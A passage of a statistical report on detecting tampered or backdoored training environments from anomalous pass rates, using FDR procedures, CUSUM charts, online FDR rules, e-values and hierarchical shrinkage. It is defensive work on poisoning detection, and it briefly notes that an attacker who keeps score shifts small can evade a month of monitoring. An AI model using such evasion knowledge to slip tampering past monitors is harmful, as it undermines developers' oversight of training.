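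Even with perfect p-values, the guarantee applies only to the average over many rounds. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that nobody can control the share of false alarms in each round. If every environment is clean, any round with a flag has a false share of 100%, so keeping the average at or below q = 0.10 requires flagging nothing in at least nine rounds out of ten.

### Results in the running example

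With 5,000 environments and q = 0.10, an environment that is the only one flagged must have a p-value below 0.00002, or z > 4.11. If the scores are normal and independent, the procedure finds an average of about 0.5 tampered environments per round, out of 20, and raises about 0.2 false flags. It finds no tampered environments in roughly two rounds out of three. Bonferroni at the same level finds an average of 0.35 tampered environments per round.

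The false discovery rate is just under 10%, as guaranteed, but that average includes the about 61% of rounds that produce no flags and count as zero. In the rounds that do produce flags, about a quarter of the flags are false on average.

The gain over Bonferroni is small in the running example because tampering is both rare and weak. The gain was larger in Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, where at least a quarter of the tests in every collection involved a real effect, and it grew with that share. With 32 tests, all on real effects of varying strength, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and their procedure 65%. With four tests, half of them on real effects, the figures were 62% and 70%. In the running example the share is 0.4%, which leaves few tampered environments with p-values small enough to relax the cut-off for the rest.

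Hennhöfer and colleagues show that the procedure can work well when anomalies stand out. They used it with a standard anomaly detector on a public dataset from the space shuttle, with the level set to 0.20. It found 99% of the anomalies, and the observed share of false alarms was 18%.

Conformal p-values create a further difficulty when the trusted set is small. With 999 trusted environments, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. To flag k of 5,000 environments at q = 0.10, the procedure needs k p-values no larger than 0.00002k, so k must be at least 50. Reaching that minimum would take 50 environments that score higher than every trusted one. On average about 5 clean environments would do so, and even if all 20 tampered ones did too, the total would be only about 25. To be able to flag a single environment on its own, the developer would need at least 49,999 trusted ones.

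### Estimating how many environments are clean

Because the false discovery rate is at most q·m₀/m, the procedure is stricter than necessary when many environments are not clean. If only half are clean, a level of 0.10 gives a rate of at most 5%, and the developer could double the level to 0.20 without exceeding 10%.

In 2002 the statistician John Storey proposed a simple way to estimate the clean share, π₀. Since only clean environments have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, almost all the large p-values should come from them. For a chosen point λ, often 0.5, the estimate is

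π̂₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

The developer then runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at level q/π̂₀. Two of the ten p-values in the table exceed 0.5, so π̂₀ = 2/5 = 0.4. The level rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the procedure flags six environments instead of four. The estimate is very unstable with so few tests. If the p-value of 0.41 had been 0.51, π̂₀ would have been 0.6 and the procedure would have flagged five environments.

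Adjustments of this kind help when real effects are common. In *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, Gandy and Lau (2012) simulated 100 data streams that could move in and out of a faulty state, with about seven in eight faulty in the long run. Two procedures that first estimate the number of clean streams came closer to the 5% target than the original procedure, which stayed unnecessarily far below it.

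Estimating the share of untampered environments brings almost no benefit when only 20 in 5,000 are tampered. Even a perfect estimate of 99.6% would raise the level only from 0.10 to 0.1004. With λ = 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, more than three times the share of tampered environments, so the developer can't use it to determine whether any tampering has occurred.

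### The probability for a single environment

A false discovery rate of 10% applies to the whole list of flagged environments, so it doesn't mean that each one has a 10% chance of being clean. Those at the top of the list are usually much less likely to be clean than those that barely met the threshold for being flagged.

Efron's local false discovery rate gives a figure for each score. It rests on the two-groups model, in which a share π₀ of the scores comes from the null distribution, with density f₀(z), and the rest from some other distribution, with density f₁(z). The density of all scores together is

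f(z) = π₀f₀(z) + (1 − π₀)f₁(z).

The local false discovery rate is the probability that an environment is clean, given its exact score:

fdr(z) = π₀f₀(z) / f(z).

In the running example, π₀ is 0.996, f₀ is a standard normal density, and f₁ is the same curve centred on 2. For each score, the table compares the local rate with the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of all flags if the developer flags everything that scores higher.

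| z-score | Chance that an environment with exactly this score is clean | False share among all scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 82% | 68% |
| 4 | 38% | 26% |
| 5 | 8% | 5% |

The right-hand column averages the local rates above the threshold, so it is always lower than the rate at the threshold. A developer who flagged everything above 4 and took 26% as the chance that each flag was a false alarm would be too confident about an environment that scored 4.1 and too cautious about one that scored 5. The local rate is the relevant number for deciding what to do with a single environment.

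The local rate is hard to estimate when tampering is rare. The developer can estimate f by fitting a smooth curve to the histogram of scores, but on average fewer than three of the 5,000 scores would fall between 3.5 and 4.5. The estimate at z = 4 would then depend mostly on assumptions about how common tampering is and how far it shifts a score. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't require either assumption.

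### When scores are correlated

The short proof assumes that each clean environment's p-value is independent of the others. This assumption fails when environments share a model, a grading library or a set of trusted comparisons.

Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the guarantee still holds under a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, learning that one clean environment has a high score must never make high scores elsewhere less likely. Normally distributed scores tested in one direction meet this condition if no two of them are negatively correlated. The condition seems plausible for many environments, because most shared causes push scores the same way. It could fail if the training procedure gives some environments more practice at the expense of others, since one group's scores might then rise as another's fall.

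For arbitrary dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide the level by

c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is close to the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58. For the ten p-values c is 2.93, so a level of 0.10 becomes 0.034 and the list shrinks from four flags to two, the same as Bonferroni's. For 5,000 environments c is about 9.1 and the level becomes 0.011. In the running example with independent scores, the corrected procedure would find about 0.1 of the 20 tampered environments, less than Bonferroni at the same nominal level. The correction protects against patterns of dependence that rarely occur in practice, and a developer with no particular reason to expect negative correlations can probably do without it.

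Positive dependence leaves the average false share under control but makes individual rounds much less predictable, a separate problem that the correction doesn't solve. In the most extreme case, all 5,000 environments are clean and always have identical scores. At q = 0.10, nine rounds out of ten then produce no flags and one flags all 5,000, so the false discovery rate is exactly 10%.

Even much weaker correlation makes the number of false flags vary more from round to round. At a fixed threshold of z > 3, the running example averages about 7 false flags, and independent scores rarely produce more than 12. If every pair of scores instead has a correlation of 0.1 because of one shared source of noise, the average is still 7, but a typical round has about 4 false flags, and a round in which the shared noise is two standard deviations above its mean has about 31. A team that had planned for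 7 wasted inspections could not handle that many, even though nothing was wrong with its method.

Subtracting the median change across the collection doesn't remove noise shared by only some environments, such as those with the same grader. A burst of flags on environments that share a component is therefore a reason to check that component before inspecting the environments one by one.

### Experience with hospitals

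Ignoring multiple testing can lead to a large share of false alarms, as hospital ratings illustrate. The American company HealthGrades rated hospitals as significantly better or worse than expected if they fell outside a central 90% region, so chance alone would put 5% of hospitals in each group. It reported 10% to 15% in each. Spiegelhalter and colleagues conclude that between a third and a half of the hospitals it singled out were false positives.

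By the same arithmetic, up to about half of the 16 English trusts flagged for their changes in MRSA rates could be false positives. Three of the 168 trusts fell outside the wider 99.8% limits. About 0.3 would be expected to do so by chance, so the estimated share of false positives among the three is 11%.

Jones, Ohlssen and Spiegelhalter made this approach systematic in *Use of the False Discovery Rate When Comparing Multiple Healthcare Providers* (2008). They tested each provider against a common average and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to set the limits of a funnel plot, which plots each provider's rate against the precision of its data. Regulators already used funnel plots with fixed limits, so they could adopt the method without changing much else. Its definition of normal is strict, because it counts any deviation from the average beyond sampling error as a discovery.

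Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, later argued for allowing some normal variation between providers, as the additive correction does. In their data on *Clostridium difficile* infections in 163 English trusts, the variance between trusts was 0.23 and the average sampling variance was 0.04. A trust with average sampling variance and a z-score of 3 against the common mean has a one-sided p-value of 0.0013, which rises to about 0.12 once the test allows for the normal variation between trusts. In their data on heart surgery in 37 New York hospitals, where risk adjustment was much better, the variance between hospitals was 0.04 and the average sampling variance was 0.21. The same z-score then gives a p-value of about 0.003 after allowing for normal variation. A false discovery procedure applied to p-values from the common-mean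 test would therefore work well for the New York hospitals but badly for the English trusts.

In *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units*, Solomon, Kasza and Moran (2014) combined this broader kind of null distribution with false discovery control. They compared observed with expected deaths among 523,462 patients in 144 units from 2000 to 2010. Unadjusted 95% limits flagged 15 units, nine for high mortality and six for low. At a false discovery rate of 5%, seven units remained flagged, all for high mortality, and the Bonferroni limits were even stricter.

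Three of the seven had unusual patients or poor records. In one, only 3.2% of patients were recorded as on a ventilator, against 32.4% in comparable units, so the model may have underestimated how ill the patients were. The other four had no obvious explanation of this kind.

The seven flags also depend on how Solomon and colleagues built their null distribution. They removed the units in roughly the most extreme 10% on each side, then refitted the model to the rest. This removed 27 units, about as many as the 29 that a 20% criterion would pick out by chance. The estimated variance between units then fell by 55%, from 0.078 to 0.035. But cutting 10% off each end of a normal distribution with no outliers reduces its variance by about 56%. The second null distribution may therefore be too narrow, in which case the real false discovery rate could be well above 5%.

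### Choosing the level

False discovery rate levels of 5% and 10% are conventions from scientific research, where a false discovery can mislead other researchers for years. A false flag on an environment leads to one unnecessary inspection. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the false discovery rate as the share of investigation effort that is wasted, and say the acceptable level depends on the consequences of acting on a false alarm. They also warn that too many false alarms erode trust in the whole system.

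The local rate makes it possible to compare the cost of an inspection directly with the cost of missing tampering. If an inspection always recognises tampering, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of tampering multiplied by the cost of a miss exceeds the cost of the inspection. In the running example, an environment with a z-score of 3 has an 18% chance of having been tampered with, so an inspection is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 5.6 times as much as the inspection. At a z-score of 2, the chance is 3% and a miss has to cost about 35 times as much. If inspections catch only half of the tampering, both ratios double.

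By this standard, q = 0.10 is far too strict for the example. An environment that scores 4.1 just misses the cut-off for a lone flag, even though there is a two-in-three chance that someone has tampered with it. Not inspecting it makes sense only if a miss would cost the developer less than 1.5 times as much as an inspection, and a working backdoor would presumably cost far more.

These probabilities assume that 0.4% of environments have been tampered with. If the true share were a hundred times lower, an environment with a score of 4.1 would have only a 2% chance of having been tampered with. The developer can't estimate such a small share from the scores, so it has to guess, and an honest guess might span several orders of magnitude. It can still check whether a chosen level would be reasonable across that range.

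A simpler approach is to inspect as many environments as the team has time for, starting with the highest score. With 50 inspections per round, the running example yields about 7 tampered environments and 43 clean ones, a false discovery rate of 86%. That rate would be unacceptable in a scientific paper, but some of the 43 inspections would probably turn up accidental faults worth fixing. The team can still use the estimate in the last column of the first table to predict roughly how many flags will be false.

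Finding one tampered environment may also be much more useful than finding each additional one, because the developer would presumably then inspect everything else from that supplier. In that case, the probability of finding at least one of the 20 matters most. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10 has about a 33% chance of doing so. The plain threshold of z > 3 has a 97% chance if the scores are independent, but it leads to about 7 wasted inspections per round.

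## Repeating the checks throughout a training run

In the running example, a threshold of z > 3 raises about 7 false flags per round. If the developer repeats the check daily for 30 days, and each day's scores are independent of the last, it raises about 200 false flags on nearly as many different clean environments. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a milder version of the same problem. If no environment has been tampered with, a daily level of q = 0.10 gives a 10% chance of a false flag each day and a 96% chance of at least one over 30 days.

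Repeating the checks also provides new evidence. Over the 30 days, about 19 of the 20 tampered environments exceed z = 3 at least twice, but only about 4 of the 4,980 clean ones do. A method that combines evidence across days can therefore distinguish tampered environments from clean ones far better than any single round can, as long as it limits errors across days as well as across environments.

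These figures assume that the noise is independent from day to day. But an environment that is easier than predicted scores high every day, so adding up its scores makes it look more suspicious. The methods below avoid this by comparing each environment with its own earlier baseline, after subtracting the movement common to all environments. They therefore can't detect tampering that predates the baseline. This section assumes that the tampering arrives during the run, perhaps in a supplier's update, and raises the daily scores of the 20 environments by 2 standard deviations from then on.

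### A false discovery procedure at every check

Gandy and Lau give every data stream a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool that industrial quality control has used since the 1950s. If xₜ is the z-score on day t and Δ is the shift to detect, the chart starts at zero and follows

Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − Δ/2, 0).

With Δ = 2, the chart for a clean environment tends to fall by 1 per day and stays near zero, while the chart for a tampered environment rises by 1 per day on average. Daily scores of 0.4, 2.6, 1.1, 2.9 and 1.8 take the chart to 0, 1.6, 1.7, 3.6 and 4.4. None of these scores exceeds 3, but a clean environment's chart would be at 4.4 or above only about 0.005% of the time.

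Each day, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Calculate how Sₜ would be distributed on that day if the environment had been clean throughout.
2. Use this distribution to turn each environment's chart value into a p-value.
3. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the day's p-values.

At q = 0.10, a lone flag among 5,000 environments requires a p-value below 0.00002, which corresponds to a chart value of about 4.8. A tampered environment reaches that value after five or six days on average. In a single round, the same procedure found only about 0.5 of the 20 tampered environments.

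Traditional charts restart at zero after an alarm, because an engineer has stopped the machine and reset it. Gandy and Lau designed their charts with hospitals in mind, which stay open after an alarm, so the charts keep running. They also cap the chart's value, because a very high value takes a long time to fall after the problem ends. In their example, a stream is faulty from time 20 to time 60. The capped chart signals from 33 to 66, and the uncapped one from 33 to 86.

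The guarantee depends on what counts as a false flag. It covers flags on streams that have been clean since monitoring began or since their chart was last at zero. It doesn't cover a flag on an environment that a supplier has repaired but whose chart hasn't yet returned to zero. Developers who want to know whether an environment is currently faulty need to check it again.

The larger limitation is that the guarantee applies to each day separately. *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (Li, 2017) shows that the share of alarms that are false over a whole period can be much higher than the daily rate, contrary to what earlier work assumed. With CUSUM charts, false alarms come in clusters, because a chart that is high today will probably be high tomorrow. In Li's simulations with 100 clean streams, a daily level of 4.9% gave an average of 200 checks before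 the first false alarm. If each day's alarms had been independent, the average would have been about 20.

Li also shows that running each day at q/T keeps the overall rate at or below q. This works because the false share of all flags over T days can't exceed the largest daily false share, and the expected value of that largest share is at most the sum of the daily rates. Li considers the method extremely conservative when T is large, but in the running example it delays detection by less than two days. The daily level falls from 10% to 0.33%, which raises the chart value needed for a lone flag from 4.8 to about 6.5, and a tampered chart rises by about 1 per day. If the tampering were weaker, with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, the same adjustment would add about 27 days.

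Li's own procedure has two stages. The first combines the charts of all streams to test whether anything has changed, with a threshold that sets the average time to a false alarm. Only if that test raises an alarm does the second stage flag individual streams, using a threshold that limits the expected number of false flags as a share of all streams. Li compared this procedure with an earlier method that uses a single daily FDR level, with both set to run for an average of 500 checks before a false alarm. When 20 of 100 streams had changed, the two-stage procedure needed 31 to 42 checks to find them all, depending on how many false flags it allowed, and the earlier method needed 53. When only one stream had changed, the two-stage procedure was slower, taking 66 to 68 checks against 58. The limit on false flags also needs care in a large collection, because a limit of 1% allows one false flag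 per alarm among 100 streams but 50 among 5,000.

### Spending and earning back an error budget

Suppliers also deliver new environments during a run, and the developer may want to accept or reject each one on arrival. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't do this, because it needs all the p-values at once. Online FDR rules set a threshold for each test using only the results of earlier tests.

Foster and Stine proposed the first such rule, alpha-investing, in 2008. It starts with a budget, called wealth, and every test uses some of it. A flag earns some back, since a longer list of flags can include more false ones at the same FDR. A later rule called LORD keeps

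(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ) / max(Rₜ, 1) ≤ q,

where αᵢ is the p-value threshold for test i and Rₜ is the number of flags so far. The numerator is at least the expected number of false flags, so the fraction overestimates the false share. One way to satisfy the condition is to choose a starting wealth w₀ below q and decreasing weights γ₁, γ₂, … that sum to 1. If ρⱼ is the position of the j-th flag, and γ is zero for positions below 1, the threshold is

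αₜ = w₀(γₜ − γₜ₋ρ₁) + q(γₜ₋ρ₁ + γₜ₋ρ₂ + …).

Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018) point out in *SAFFRON* that LORD deducts from the error budget for every test, including tests of faulty environments, which can't produce a false flag. SAFFRON deducts only for p-values above a cut-off λ, usually 0.5, and doubles the deduction to compensate. When many environments are faulty, fewer p-values exceed the cut-off, so the budget lasts longer.

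The table follows both rules through seven tests with q = 0.10, w₀ = 0.05 and γⱼ = 1/(j(j + 1)).

| Test | p-value | LORD threshold | SAFFRON threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0083 | 0.0042 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0042 (flag) | 0.0042 (flag) |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.0275 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.0100 (flag) | 0.0063 (flag) |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.0554 | 0.0313 |
| 7 | 0.015 | 0.0201 (flag) | 0.0117 |

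LORD flags the last environment only because it flagged two others shortly before. If that environment had been tested third, its p-value of 0.015 would have missed the threshold by a wide margin. The order in which suppliers deliver their environments can therefore decide which ones the developer inspects. SAFFRON does worse here because three of the first six p-values exceed its cut-off, so the tests that use none of its error allowance are too few to make up for the others using twice as much. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) say in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that SAFFRON improves on LORD only slightly, and typically only when more than half of the cases are anomalous.

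Rare tampering causes a more serious problem, because the thresholds keep shrinking when no test raises a flag. Eventually no realistic p-value is small enough to raise one, which researchers call alpha-death. With the weights in the table, LORD's threshold after 5,000 tests without a flag is about 0.000000002, or z > 5.9. Weights that decrease more slowly help, but they leave less of the budget for the early tests.

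Rebjock and colleagues prevent alpha-death by multiplying the weight of every past decision by a factor δ, slightly below 1, at each new test. They control the proportion of false flags using these discounted weights. The threshold then never falls below qη(1 − δ), where η is a small constant in their error measure. In simulated sequences of 20,000 tests with δ = 0.99, the ordinary rules stopped detecting anomalies as these became rarer, while the discounted rules still detected a substantial fraction but raised more false flags. On real server data, in which 4.2% of time points were anomalous, neither kind of rule controlled the ordinary FDR very precisely, but both came closer to the target on the discounted measure.

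The discounted measure is much weaker than it sounds for a collection of this size. A discount factor of δ = 0.99 gives the rule a memory of about 100 tests, or 2% of one daily round. Even with η = 1, the minimum threshold would be 0.001, which would produce about 5 false flags per day indefinitely. Extending the memory to a month's 150,000 tests would require a δ so close to 1 that the minimum threshold would fall to 0.0000007, the same as a Bonferroni correction for all 150,000. Rebjock and colleagues also found that their rules trade detections against false flags about as well as a fixed threshold does. The advantage of the rules is that users can choose the target FDR in advance, without labelled examples.

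LORD and SAFFRON also assume independent p-values. Correcting for dependence as Benjamini and Yekutieli do would eventually make the thresholds negligible, because the divisor keeps growing with the number of tests. Rebjock and colleagues instead assume that each p-value depends only on the previous L p-values, and they delay the reward for each flag by L tests. Their method controls a slightly different quantity, the expected number of false flags divided by the sum of η and the expected number of all flags. All the environments checked on one day share a model, so L would have to be at least 5,000 here. Online rules therefore seem better suited to testing each new environment once, when it arrives, than to repeating daily checks on the whole collection.

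### Evidence that stays valid whenever monitoring stops

A p-value is only valid if the developer decides in advance when to calculate it. Someone who checks it every day and stops when it looks bad will eventually find a small one, even if the environment is clean. E-values allow this kind of checking. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the environment is clean, so a large value is suspicious. It is like the payoff of a player who starts with 1 unit and bets on a fair game. The player can't expect to end up with more than 1 unit and, by Markov's inequality, has at most a 1% chance of ending up with 100 or more. A payoff of 100 is therefore good evidence that the game isn't fair.

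For normal scores and a suspected shift of 2, the running total starts at 1 and each day's bet multiplies it by exp(2x − 2), where x is that day's z-score. A score of 0 multiplies the total by about 0.14, a score of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 3 multiplies it by about 55. The running total is called an e-process if its expected value for a clean environment is at most 1 when the developer stops, whatever stopping rule they use.

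*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. The adapted procedure, e-BH, sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(qk), and flags the top k. With 5,000 environments and q = 0.10, flagging one environment requires an e-value of at least 50,000, flagging two requires at least 25,000 each, and flagging 20 requires at least 2,500 each. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes that e-BH is equivalent to applying the original procedure to 1/e.

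The proof is even shorter than for p-values. If the procedure raises R flags, every flagged environment has an e-value of at least m/(qR). Each false flag adds 1/R to the share of flags that are false, and 1/R is at most q/m times that environment's e-value. Summing over the m₀ clean environments, whose e-values each have an expected value of at most 1, gives an expected false share of at most q·m₀/m. The argument doesn't require independence, so e-BH needs no correction when environments share a grader or other software. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the e-values don't have to be valid individually, as long as the expected values for all the clean environments add up to no more than the number of tests. *e-GAI* (2025) also uses e-values in online rules, with versions of LORD and SAFFRON.

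E-values are weak in a single round. One day's score would have to exceed 6.4 to produce an e-value of 50,000, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags a lone score of 4.11. Wang and Ramdas say that p-values often detect more when their assumptions hold. But e-values accumulate quickly over repeated rounds. A tampered environment's running total grows by a factor of about 7.4 on a typical day, so it reaches 50,000 in five or six days, much like the CUSUM chart.

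That estimate assumes the betting starts when the tampering does. A clean environment's total typically shrinks by the same factor every day, so if the tampering starts on day 15, the first two weeks of losses take about two more weeks to recover. One solution is to start a new bet every day and divide the initial unit among the possible starting days. If day j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), the shares add up to 1 however long the monitoring lasts, and the total is still an e-process. But late days get small shares, so a bet that starts on day 20 has to multiply its stake by 21 million to trigger a lone flag. That takes a little over eight days instead of five or six.

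### Why an average time to a false alarm isn't enough

Industrial monitoring usually controls the average run length, which is the average time to the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that this conflicts with FDR control. If the average run length is finite, a clean collection will eventually produce an alarm. If the developer stops and reports at that moment, every flag in the report is false, so the FDR is 100%. Increasing the average run length to 10,000 checks delays the report but doesn't lower its FDR.

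Ordinary FDR control at every stopping time therefore requires an infinite average run length. In a clean collection, the monitor must have some chance of never raising an alarm, however long it runs. Earlier procedures achieved this by raising their CUSUM thresholds over time. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) warns that such procedures can be slow to detect late changes.

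Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience. It is the FDR at the moment of stopping divided by the expected monitoring time, in the worst case over all stopping rules and all possible times of change. If this ratio is at most α, any rule that stops within B checks on average has an FDR of at most αB. The limit on the FDR is therefore low for short monitoring periods and rises with their expected length.

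To control this ratio, they use what are called e-detectors, whose expected value in a clean stream may grow by up to 1 per check. One version starts a new bet of a full unit at every check and adds up all the totals. If Lₜ is the day's payoff, the total follows

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ.

Their procedure, e-d-BH, applies the e-BH rule to these totals at level α. For 30 days and an overall FDR of 10%, α is 0.10/30, and an environment must reach a total of 1.5 million to be flagged alone. A tampered environment reaches that total about seven days after the tampering starts, regardless of the start date. The developer can stop at any point within the 30 days, including at the first flag, and the expected share of false flags stays at or below 10%.

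The conflict therefore matters much less for a single training run than for monitoring without an end date. If the end is known, the developer can also get ordinary FDR control from an e-process by dividing the initial unit equally among the 30 starting days. A bet on the right day then needs exactly the same growth. But if the developer uses the same collection in many successive runs, each with its own error budget, false alarms become as certain as before unless the budgets shrink.

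### Delay and false alarms in simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared several procedures on 100 simulated streams for up to 400 checks, aiming for an FDR of 5%. They stopped each run at its first report. The table shows their results when no stream changed, and when 50 streams shifted by 0.5 standard deviations at check 101.

| Procedure | FDR, no changes | FDR, 50 changes | Changed streams in first report (average) |
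|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% at each check | 91% | 62% | 1.2 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| MD-FDR (Bayesian) | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Posterior LFDR (Bayesian) | 95% | 69% | 0.4 |

Without a time adjustment, Gandy and Lau's method almost always produced a false report in a clean system, even though it met its own guarantee at each check. With the adjustment, it took 38 to 39 checks to report a change, compared with 29 for e-d-BH. Part of this gap may exist because the adjustment is stricter than it needs to be. When nothing changed, the adjusted method produced a false report in 0.4% of runs, far below the permitted 5%, so a less strict adjustment might be nearly as fast as e-d-BH.

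The Bayesian procedures assume a probability distribution for when each stream changes, and their guarantees hold on average over that distribution. In these simulations, it gave each stream a 50% chance of changing at some point. When the data followed this assumption, posterior LFDR reported much sooner than e-d-BH and kept its FDR below the target, but almost all of its reports were false when nothing changed. Relying on such an assumption seems dangerous for a developer, since nobody knows how often suppliers tamper with environments.

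In a separate experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured how many checks it took to identify 80% of the changed streams when 10 of 100 had changed. Their procedure took 85 checks, and a Bonferroni version of it took 104. Separate charts, with no correction for the number of streams, took only 61, but they raised a false alarm 97% of the time when no stream had changed.

All of these methods would be slow to find tampering that shifts scores only slightly. Halme and Koivunen give a classical lower bound on the delay for a shift of Δ, approximately the logarithm of the average run length, divided by Δ²/2. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay. In the running example, e-d-BH needs about 7 days for a shift of 2, about 28 for a shift of 1 and about 114 for a shift of 0.5. A careful attacker could keep the shift too small for a month of monitoring to detect.

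Small errors in the baseline accumulate just as the effects of tampering do. Suppose the model learns slightly faster in one clean environment than in the others, so that environment's score stays 0.5 standard deviations too high. The probability that its CUSUM chart is above 4.8 on a given day then rises from 0.00002 to about 0.004. E-values based on the normal distribution are also sensitive to errors in the baseline. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, the expected payoff of each day's bet is about 4 instead of 1, and the guarantee fails.

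More cautious bets depend less on the distribution of the scores. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also test a bet that pays 1.5 if the score is above zero and 0.5 if it is below. This bet is valid whenever a clean score is no more likely to be positive than negative, given everything that has happened so far. A wider spread or a few extreme scores therefore don't invalidate it, but a persistent upward drift would. It is also much slower to detect tampering. In the running example, a tampered environment would need about four weeks to reach the 50,000 that e-BH requires for a lone flag, even if the betting started on the day the tampering began.

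## Shrinking noisy estimates with hierarchical models

The methods so far test whether an environment's score is too high to be chance, but they don't estimate how far its true pass rate is from the prediction. A team may need that estimate to choose between an environment that looks very odd after 8 rollouts and one that looks mildly odd after 512. Hierarchical models provide this estimate by treating the environments' true pass rates as draws from a common distribution. The developer estimates that distribution from the whole collection, then moves each environment's estimate toward the average, which is called shrinkage. Estimates based on fewer rollouts move further.

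### The normal model

Let y be an environment's observed excess, meaning its observed pass rate minus the predicted one, and let θ be its true excess. The simplest model has two levels:

y ~ N(θ, s²)

θ ~ N(μ, τ²)

As in the additive correction that hospital regulators use, s² is the sampling variance from luck in the rollouts and τ is the standard deviation of the true excesses across environments. Multiplying the two normal densities gives another normal distribution for θ, called the posterior, with

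mean = μ + w(y − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

and a standard deviation of s√w. The weight w is the share of the observed excess that survives. It approaches 1 when the rollouts are plentiful and 0 when they are few or when environments hardly differ.

The table applies this to three environments, each with a predicted pass rate of 50%, using an average excess μ of zero and a between-environment standard deviation τ of 0.05. An excess of 0.25 means 25 percentage points.

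| Rollouts | Observed excess | z-score (rollout luck only) | Weight w | Shrunken excess | Chance that the true excess is above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 512 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 21% |
| 8,192 | 0.03 | 5.4 | 0.99 | 0.03 | practically 0% |

The first environment has the largest observed excess but the smallest shrunken one. With 8 rollouts, s is 0.18, so an observed excess of 0.25 could easily arise by chance, whereas a true excess that large would be five standard deviations from the mean of the true excesses. Ranking by z-score also puts the first environment last, but it puts the third first, because with 8,192 rollouts even a trivial difference of 3 points is statistically clear. The second environment ranks first only when the shrunken estimates are used.

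The last column is an exceedance probability, the posterior probability that the true value lies above a chosen limit. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a white paper by six statisticians for the US Medicare agency, proposes basing readmission penalties on the probability that a hospital's true ratio of actual to expected readmissions exceeds 1. The rule at the time penalised any hospital with more readmissions than expected, so 11 against an expected 10 counted the same as 110 against 100.

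Shrinking an estimate corrects for luck in the rollouts, but it doesn't explain why a pass rate is high. The second environment's true pass rate is almost certainly above its prediction, but an excess of 0.08 is only 1.7 times the ordinary spread between environments. Even without tampering, several environments in every hundred would exceed their predictions by at least that much.

### Pass counts

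Like the simple z-score, the normal model works badly for very hard or very easy tasks. The usual alternative for counts assumes that the true pass rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After y passes in n rollouts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + y and b + n − y, and its mean is

(a + y) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore acts like a + b extra rollouts, of which a passed. A mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.05 correspond to a = b = 49.5. With this prior, the estimate is 55.5/107, or 51.9%, for 6 passes in 8 rollouts and 58.3% for 307 passes in 512, matching the normal model's estimates.

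For hard tasks, the normal and beta models still give similar means but can differ on the probability of a high pass rate. Suppose true pass rates average 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and an environment has 4 passes in 64. Both models estimate a true rate of about 3%. The normal model gives a 1.2% chance that the true rate is above 5%, while the beta model puts that chance at about 5% because its right tail is longer. Graders that award partial credit need a model with more than two outcomes. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) treats each result in a language model evaluation as one of several categories.

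### Adding a level for suppliers

Environments from the same supplier share authors, tools and habits, so their pass rates probably resemble each other. A three-level model allows for this. For environment i from supplier j, the number of passes is binomial with a true pass rate p that satisfies

log-odds(p) = log-odds(predicted rate) + μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ.

The supplier effect uⱼ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ω, and the environment effect vᵢⱼ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Rollouts are the lowest level, environments the middle and suppliers the top.

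The arithmetic is easier to follow with normally distributed excesses. If a supplier has k environments with the same number of rollouts each, and their average excess is ȳ, then the estimated supplier effect (with μ = 0) is

û = ȳ × ω² / (ω² + (τ² + s²)/k),

and the estimate for one of its environments is û + w(y − û). Each environment shrinks toward its supplier, and the supplier shrinks toward the overall average.

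In an example with ω = 0.02, τ = 0.05 and 64 rollouts per environment at a predicted rate of 50%, a supplier with 100 environments and an average excess of 0.03 has an estimated effect of û = 0.026. One of its environments with an observed excess of 0.15 gets an estimate of 0.074. The same environment would get 0.059 if its supplier's average excess were zero. If the supplier had delivered only 5 environments with the same average excess of 0.03, its effect would shrink to 0.007 and the environment's estimate would be 0.063. The supplier effect û is one possible supplier suspicion score, a single number that combines the evidence from all of a supplier's environments.

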